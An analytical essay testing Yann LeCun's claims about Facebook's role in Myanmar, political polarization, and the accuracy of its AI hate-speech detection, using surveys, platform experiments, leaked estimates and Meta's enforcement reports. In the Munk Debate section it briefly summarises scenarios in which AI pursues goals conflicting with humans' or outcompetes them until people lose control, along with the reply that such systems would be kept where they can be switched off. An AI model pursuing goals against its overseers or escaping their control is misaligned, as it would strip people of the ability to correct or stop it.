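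Facebook did correct its approach, but the largest part of the correction came a year after the mass expulsions and roughly four years after the first warnings. Its response looks quick only if measured from 2018. This timing does not establish how much of the violence would have happened without the site, and the UN mission called for an independent investigation of that question.

The technical part of LeCun's account holds up fairly well, though it has the same problem of timing. In 2018 Reuters found that Facebook's software had translated a Burmese post urging people to kill Rohingya as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". A year later, a Facebook team came first in both directions of an international Burmese-English translation contest, which is decent support for the claim of "the world's best". Facebook also reported that the share of removed hate speech in Myanmar that it found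 before users reported it rose from 13% in late 2017 to 52% by mid-2018, although that figure leaves out posts that nobody caught.

Later evidence was less favourable to Facebook. According to a 2021 Fortune article on leaked company documents, extremist language flourished in Myanmar because the company lacked moderators and software that could handle the languages spoken there. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight test advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya. Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before they could run. The test was small, and Facebook reviews advertisements differently from ordinary posts, but it concerned the same country and subject that LeCun had used to illustrate the company's progress.

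### Is polarization American, and older than Facebook?

LeCun also used Twitter to dispute the broader charge that Facebook divides people politically. He wrote that rising polarization was "a uniquely American phenomenon" that had started before Facebook existed. He added that polarization had decreased in many other countries over the previous decade, although people there used Facebook just as much. He blamed cable news and talk radio.

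He did not name a study, but a relevant one had been public for over a year. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2020) compared surveys from nine wealthy democracies. The final version of the paper used 149 surveys from twelve countries. Affective polarization is dislike of people who support the opposing party. The surveys asked people how warmly they felt towards each party, and the economists converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50, and a country's score is the average gap among its party supporters.

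| Country | Change per decade, whole period (points) | Change per decade after 2000 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | +3.4 |
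| Germany | −3.7 | −2.4 |

LeCun was right that the American rise in polarization began before Facebook, which launched in 2004. The average gap in the United States grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020, and the economists noted that it grew rapidly during the 1990s. He was also right that the United States stands out, but "uniquely American" is too strong, because five other countries also had upward trends.

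His statement about the previous decade has the least support. Six countries became less polarized over the whole period, but after 2000 only Germany and Britain did, and Britain's decline was close to zero. Most of the post-2000 estimates rest on only three to seven surveys per country, so the smaller differences mean little. Even so, the data do not show many countries becoming less polarized while they used Facebook.

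The evidence on cable news got weaker between the two versions. In 2020 Boxell and colleagues thought their results fitted explanations specific to the United States, including partisan cable news, better than the spread of the internet, which had reached every country in the sample. The later version, which covered twelve countries, found a positive but not statistically significant link between polarization and the number of private 24-hour news channels. The share of people who get news online explained polarization no better. The strongest link was with polarization among politicians. The main comparison did not test talk radio.

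This kind of comparison can cast doubt on the idea that the internet polarizes every country equally, but it cannot rule out that Facebook's feed does more damage in a country with two hostile parties and partisan television than in, say, Germany. The economists acknowledged in their 2020 paper that their reasoning assumes a given cause has the same effect everywhere, though they wanted anyone who rejects that assumption to explain specifically why.

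### A cause, or something that makes it worse

LeCun's argument from history leaves open whether Facebook accelerated a trend it did not start. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Fueling The Fire* (September 2021) concluded that social media platforms are not the main cause of partisan hatred but do intensify it. According to Axios' *The anatomy of social media's mad-making machine* (2021), Paul Barrett and his co-authors reviewed more than 50 studies and interviewed dozens of researchers, activists and people from the industry. Their conclusion partly fits LeCun's claim about cable news and talk radio, but it contradicts his earlier claim that Facebook does not cause polarization, unless "cause" means "main cause".

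At first, Facebook was more cautious than its chief AI scientist. Facebook (2021) said in July that no study gave "a definitive answer" on social media's role in polarization, and it pointed to one in which people who stopped using social media became more polarized. That result appears to come from Bosnia and Herzegovina, where people who left Facebook for a week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide thought less well of other ethnic groups afterwards. By contrast, in a 2018 experiment in the United States, Hunt Allcott and colleagues had found that people who stayed off Facebook for four weeks before the midterm elections became less polarized on policy issues, though their feelings about the other party did not clearly change.

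By April 2022 Meta sounded more confident. Its *What the Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy and Daily Life* (2022) argued that research was increasingly undermining the belief that ranking algorithms polarize users by shutting them in echo chambers. It cited a finding that people who get news through search and social media see more sources they would not normally use. This is evidence against filter bubbles but not necessarily against polarization, since seeing opposing views can make people angrier.

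In June 2022 LeCun shared a New Yorker article on the academic debate, which he summarized as "it's complicated". He wrote that different studies reach opposite conclusions and that "the common narrative is probably wrong". This described the research more fairly than his claim that most serious studies were on his side, but conflicting studies are a reason to be unsure about the common narrative, not to conclude that it is false. Asterisk's *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, an essay generally sceptical of blaming social media, reports that a later systematic review of nearly 500 studies found suggestive evidence of a link between digital media and growing polarization.

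### The 2020 election experiments

In July 2023, academics and Meta employees published far better evidence about Facebook, from experiments they had run on the site around the 2020 presidential election. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what American adults saw in their feeds. The median user got 50.4% of content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. So LeCun was largely right that extreme filter bubbles are uncommon, though a fifth of Facebook's American users is tens of millions of people.

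They then ran an experiment with 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the ranking system moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed for half of the users. Those posts made up 36.2% of what the treated users saw, about a third less than the control group's 53.7%. Surveys after the election measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. None changed measurably, and the team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

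Other experiments in the project had similar results. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023) summarises two of them. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from users' feeds, and in the other they showed posts in reverse chronological order. Attitudes did not change in either experiment. In a further experiment, Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election and found effects on polarization close to zero.

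Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, told reporters there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization", according to Fortune (2023). Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director who was not involved in the research, concluded from it that the question is not simple and needs more study.

These results are LeCun's best support. They make it unlikely that Facebook's feed was changing minds quickly in late 2020, or that a modest adjustment to it would have calmed American politics. But three months is too short to rule out a slow effect. Suppose like-minded posts on Facebook had caused the entire increase in American affective polarization since 2000, 9.3 points per decade, and that the effect built up steadily. They would then have added roughly 0.2 points in three months, or 0.01 standard deviations. The smallest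 effect Nyhan and colleagues could detect was 0.019 standard deviations. The experiment would therefore have missed this effect even if it had removed all like-minded posts, and it removed only a third of them.

Nyhan and colleagues say they could not capture the effects of years of earlier use. They add that attitudes may be especially hard to shift during a contentious election, and that increasing people's exposure to like-minded content might do more harm than reducing it does good. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a letter to Science that Facebook had introduced emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced misinformation. The experiment with the chronological feed therefore partly compared that feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

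AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* objects that critics of engagement-based ranking worry about feedback loops, which the chronological feed experiment was poorly designed to detect. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, politicians and publishers keep writing for the feeds everyone else sees. Some European parties said they had turned more negative after Facebook changed its ranking objective in 2018, and such an experiment would have given them no reason to stop.

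### Experiments on X

More recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* (Becker, 2025) describes one published in *Science* in November 2025. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered users' feeds in real time without the company's cooperation, and tested it on 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more. Those who saw fewer felt warmer towards the other party by about 2 points out of 100, and those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount. Americans' ratings of the other party took about three years to fall that far, by Boxell and colleagues' measure.

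This result may differ from the Facebook result because the researchers changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded people, most of which had nothing to do with politics, and uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what users saw. Piccardi and colleagues directly targeted hostile posts. Their result weakens LeCun's claim that social media is not a cause of polarization, because it shows that the order of posts can change how people feel about opponents. It does not show how long the change lasts, or how large it would be on Facebook, where political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

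Germain Gauthier and colleagues published a longer experiment in Nature in 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks. Switching feeds in either direction did not significantly change affective polarization, which fits LeCun's position. But users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

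The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. If Facebook's ranking system had shaped its users' networks in a similar way before 2020, turning it off for three months would not have undone that. The election experiments could then have found no effect even if the system had already changed people's politics.

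## The 95% figure and "AI is the solution", 2021 to 2026

LeCun had to rely on other people's research on polarization, but on hate speech he could cite Facebook's own numbers, which looked impressive. In early 2021, Schroepfer reported in *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection* that automated systems had spotted 97% of the hate speech Facebook took down in the last quarter of 2020 before anyone flagged it. This proactive rate had been 24% in late 2017, 80.5% in late 2019 and 94.7% in the third quarter of 2020.

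Better software probably explains a good part of the rise. Facebook took down 26.9 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2020, up from 22.1 million in the previous quarter. Going by the proactive rates, the software found about 26.1 million of them before users reported them, up from about 20.9 million. Schroepfer credited the increase largely to better detection in widely spoken languages such as Spanish and Arabic. Engineers had also trained the software to interpret comments in context, since the meaning of "This is great news" depends on whether it appears under a birth announcement or news of a death.

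### From removed posts to all hate speech

In 2023 TIME asked LeCun whether he was satisfied with the percentage of hate speech that Facebook's AI correctly flagged. He called it "far from perfect" but said it was making a lot of progress, "totally due to AI". He said automatic detection had been about 25% five years earlier, and that "last year, the proportion of hate speech taken down automatically was 95%."

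Facebook's 95% figure was a share of the posts it had removed, but LeCun's wording presented it as a share of all hate speech. Most readers would conclude that only 5% of hate speech was getting through. He also did not distinguish between finding a post and removing it, although the software can find a post and leave the decision to a human reviewer.

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 hateful posts (all numbers here are invented). Facebook removes 50,000 of them, and its software found 48,500 of those before anyone reported them. The proactive rate is 48,500 divided by 50,000, or 97%. Recall is 50,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 5%, and 950,000 hateful posts stay up. If users had published 10,000,000 hateful posts and Facebook had removed the same 50,000, the proactive rate would still be 97%.

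TIME condensed and edited the interview, so some of the imprecision may not be LeCun's, and he added that there were "some false positives, some false negatives". He gave similar numbers in New York in March 2024. In Fetty's paraphrase, AI tools flagged 20 to 25% of hate speech in late 2017 and 96% five years later. This again omits that the percentages are of removed posts. The company had already warned against this reading in its response to a leak.

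### The leaked estimate and Facebook's reply

In October 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents about how much rule-breaking content Facebook's AI removed. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reproduces the opening of that report. In mid-2019 a senior engineer and research scientist estimated that automated systems removed posts that accounted for 2% of the views of rule-breaking hate speech. He thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10 to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3 to 5%. It also estimated that the systems removed 0.6% of the content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

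The March estimate came one quarter after Facebook's 97% figure. The two are compatible because, as the invented example shows, a company can use machines to find nearly everything it removes and still remove very little.

The press soon simplified the leak too. The Next Web's *Facebook wants you to believe its AI is working against hate speech* (2021) described it as action on "only 3-5% of hate". But the hate speech estimate counted views, not posts, and covered removal, not demotion. It may also undercount the software's fastest removals, because a post deleted within a second gets almost no views and adds almost nothing to the total unless the analysts estimated how many views it would otherwise have had. Even allowing generously for this, recall was probably far below 95%.

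The documents also cast doubt on LeCun's claim that the progress was totally due to AI. The Journal reported that around 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made the technology look more successful than it was. For example, if the software finds 800 posts and user reports lead to the removal of another 200, the proactive rate is 80%. If reports lead to only 50 removals, the rate rises to 94%, although the software has not improved and fewer posts are removed. These changes cannot account for the whole rise, because the number of posts the software found also grew by millions, but the proactive rate alone does not show how much of the rise came from each.

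Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied within days in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He denied that the company had misrepresented its progress. He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that prevalence is the better measure. Hate speech made up about 5 in every 10,000 content views, down by almost half in three quarters, and he attributed a significant portion of the drop to better AI. He added that counting only removals ignored the doubtful posts that the software demoted and the groups it stopped recommending.

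Rosen had a good case, because prevalence measures what users see and falls when Facebook demotes hateful posts. LeCun's defence would have been stronger if he had cited it. But 0.05% is small partly because the total includes views of harmless posts, such as holiday photos. On a site with 100 billion views a day, it would mean 50 million views of hate speech a day. An average can also hide much higher exposure in one country or minority group. And prevalence can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as people writing fewer hateful posts or the company narrowing its definition of hate speech.

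Measured prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the sampled posts. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in a single quarter. Meta attributed this to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. This rise is as large as many of the changes the company presents as progress or decline.

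Outsiders could check little of this. Rosen wrote that independent experts had broadly agreed with Facebook's approach to measurement, and that the company had committed to an audit by the accounting firm EY. An audit can confirm that a company counts correctly by its own definitions, but it does not add measures the company leaves out. The page on hateful conduct in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence, the amount of content acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts. It omits recall, although the leaked estimates suggest the company could produce at least a rough figure.

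### Whether stronger AI protects against dangerous AI

LeCun used Facebook's experience with content moderation to argue that AI can protect people from harmful uses of AI. In June 2023 he took part in the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Before the debate, the Canadian outlet The Hub asked him about people who would use powerful AI to do harm. He replied that the good people are far more numerous and better funded, and so "will have more powerful AI". His example was the removal of violent content, terrorist propaganda and hate speech from social media. "In that case, AI is the solution, it's not the problem," he said, much as he had told Harari that spring. In New York in 2024 he suggested that defenders would have to work to keep their lead, saying that the good guys' AI has "to stay ahead of the AI of the bad guys".

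The example supports a modest version of the argument. No workforce could read everything people post on Facebook, and the software found tens of millions of hateful posts that users had not reported. An attacker who wants to spread propaganda there faces a company with more money, more data and better engineers. The argument is weaker when extended to highly capable AI, because other defenders would lack Facebook's advantages.

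Every Facebook post passes through the company's computers, so it can delete the post and ban the author. But someone who uses an AI model to plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen may be running it on their own machine, out of reach of any filter. Meta began giving its models away in 2023, which makes this easier. LeCun told TIME that open models had existed for several years without massive misuse of that kind, and that the benefits justified some risk. That record was reasonable evidence about the models of the time, but today's are far more capable. In cybersecurity, defenders may still win by using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software fix, so a lead in AI may help less against a pathogen.

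Facebook can also tolerate some misses. If a filter stops 99% of 1,000 attempts, 10 succeed. Ten hateful comments can hurt the people they target, but the site keeps running and engineers can train the next filter on what the last one missed. If the attempts were releases of an engineered disease, 10 successes could be a catastrophe, and there may be no later chance to improve. A 99% success rate is also a generous assumption, given that Facebook's engineer doubted that his company's systems would soon get past 20% on hate speech, even with all its advantages.

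Another difficulty is that opponents adapt. According to Fortune (2021), AI works best when the data it analyses changes little over time, but hate speech and disinformation keep changing. People who spread hate speech invent new code words once a filter learns the old ones. An attacker with a capable AI could test thousands of variations against a defence before using one.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who debated against LeCun in Toronto, told The Hub that AI could wipe people out in three ways: it could pursue goals that conflict with ours, obey people who want to kill, or outcompete humans until they no longer control anything. LeCun's argument about the good side addresses malicious use but does little about conflicting goals, because it assumes that the defenders' AI does what they want. Acting on it could even make humans more likely to lose control, since each side would have to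 hand more decisions to machines to keep its lead.

LeCun had a separate answer on AI with bad goals. He told The Hub that engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them where they could be switched off, and improve them step by step. He said they would not build such a system if they found they could not make it safe. Tegmark thought commercial pressure had already overcome that kind of caution. LeCun also believed he had found a safe design, though he admitted nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works". These arguments don't depend on Facebook's filters, and they are a better reply to Tegmark than citing the filters.

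His favourite comparison in these interviews was the turbojet, which took decades of careful engineering to become extremely safe. TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Engineers could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people, and LeCun's argument from Facebook also depends on people surviving mistakes and correcting them.

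LeCun also told TIME, "There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent," adding that the job let him see people's motivations, which he said were not the ones outsiders imagined. That access is a reason to take him seriously on whether his colleagues meant well. It adds less to his claims about how well moderation works, since his percentages closely match the ones the company had published. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University had told Fortune in 2021 that Facebook had an interest in overstating the technology "if it will deflect further regulation".

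### Meta looks for less

In January 2025 Meta decided to rely less on the automated detection that LeCun had praised. Hendrix (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, quotes Zuckerberg as saying there were "just too many mistakes and too much censorship". Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with community notes, which users write and rate. It kept automated detection focused on illegal and severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting.

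Béjar, the former Meta engineer who later testified in Oakland, was more worried about this last change than about the fact-checkers, according to Fortune (2025). A system that waits for reports can't act on bullying until someone has already seen it.

The effects appeared within months. Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct from Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta acknowledged in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that its proactive rate had fallen in a range of policy areas. By the third quarter, proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20%, Social Media Today reported, and the rate for hateful conduct had also fallen. Meta's managers had chosen to search for less, though the company still had the technology,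 which is another reason not to treat the proactive rate as a measure of how good the AI is.

Zuckerberg had grounds to complain about mistakes. Meta was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong. LeCun's "some false positives" was therefore an understatement, at least by then. The company said it had halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, partly by switching off inaccurate systems and raising thresholds. But halving the number of removals would halve the mistakes even if the same share of removals were wrong.

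A fairer test is precision, the share of removals that are correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so Instagram at least seems to have improved. Meta also advertises that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content, but 0.1% of 200 billion posts would be 200 million.

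Fewer removals could be expected to leave more harmful material in people's feeds. Meta reported that prevalence stayed much the same in most categories. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
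| Third quarter 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second quarter 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta changed how reviewers labelled posts during that period, so these figures don't show how much of the increase users experienced. Meta credited the drop in late 2025 to automated detection, which gives LeCun's position some support.

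The figures for hateful conduct are even harder to compare over time, because Meta also relaxed its rules in January 2025. A post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. A group that uses its own definition can find a large increase while Meta's measure stays flat.

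In April 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, said Instagram had failed to remove 93% of the extremist and hateful content the League had reported. Meta replied that it had removed over two-thirds of the flagged accounts and posts before the League published, and that some had broken no rules, according to Jewish Insider's *Meta defends content moderation policies* (2026). Both may be right, because the League had given Meta two weeks to respond. Neither figure measures what the software finds on its own, because the League had reported the content to Meta.

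Researchers who had studied Facebook from the inside during the 2020 election predicted this difficulty. They wrote in Tech Policy Press that nobody outside Meta would know how the new policy affected what users see.

### Language models as moderators

Meta is moving moderation to large language models. Ben Good, its director of content policy, told a conference in April 2026 that these models, unlike the older classifiers, can analyse context on their own, which helps with Holocaust denial because so much of it is coded. In tests that Meta described in March, AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta later credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in half a year.

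These gains fit LeCun's view that better AI improves moderation, but Meta is also removing people from the process. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that Meta plans to shift more of its human review work to language models by the end of the year. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* cites reports that AI would replace 90% of Meta's content moderation, and notes that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May included staff who worked on safety. Meta said in March that people would still make the final decision when users appeal the loss of an account, but in July *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI.

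Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. This could make the figures more consistent, but if similar models remove the posts and label the samples, they may miss the same posts. A coded slur that neither detects would stay up and be counted as harmless, so the prevalence figure would understate how much hate speech users see.

LeCun had told TIME that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to truly intelligent machines. That view is compatible with using them as filters, and he had credited the transformer, the type of neural network behind them, with Facebook's progress on hate speech. *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* (Ngo, 2026) reports that he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company. He admitted in a Financial Times interview that Meta had published misleading test results for Llama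 4, its main language model of April 2025. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* lists his other complaints from that interview, about Zuckerberg's fury and a wave of departures, which also concerned the company's AI research.
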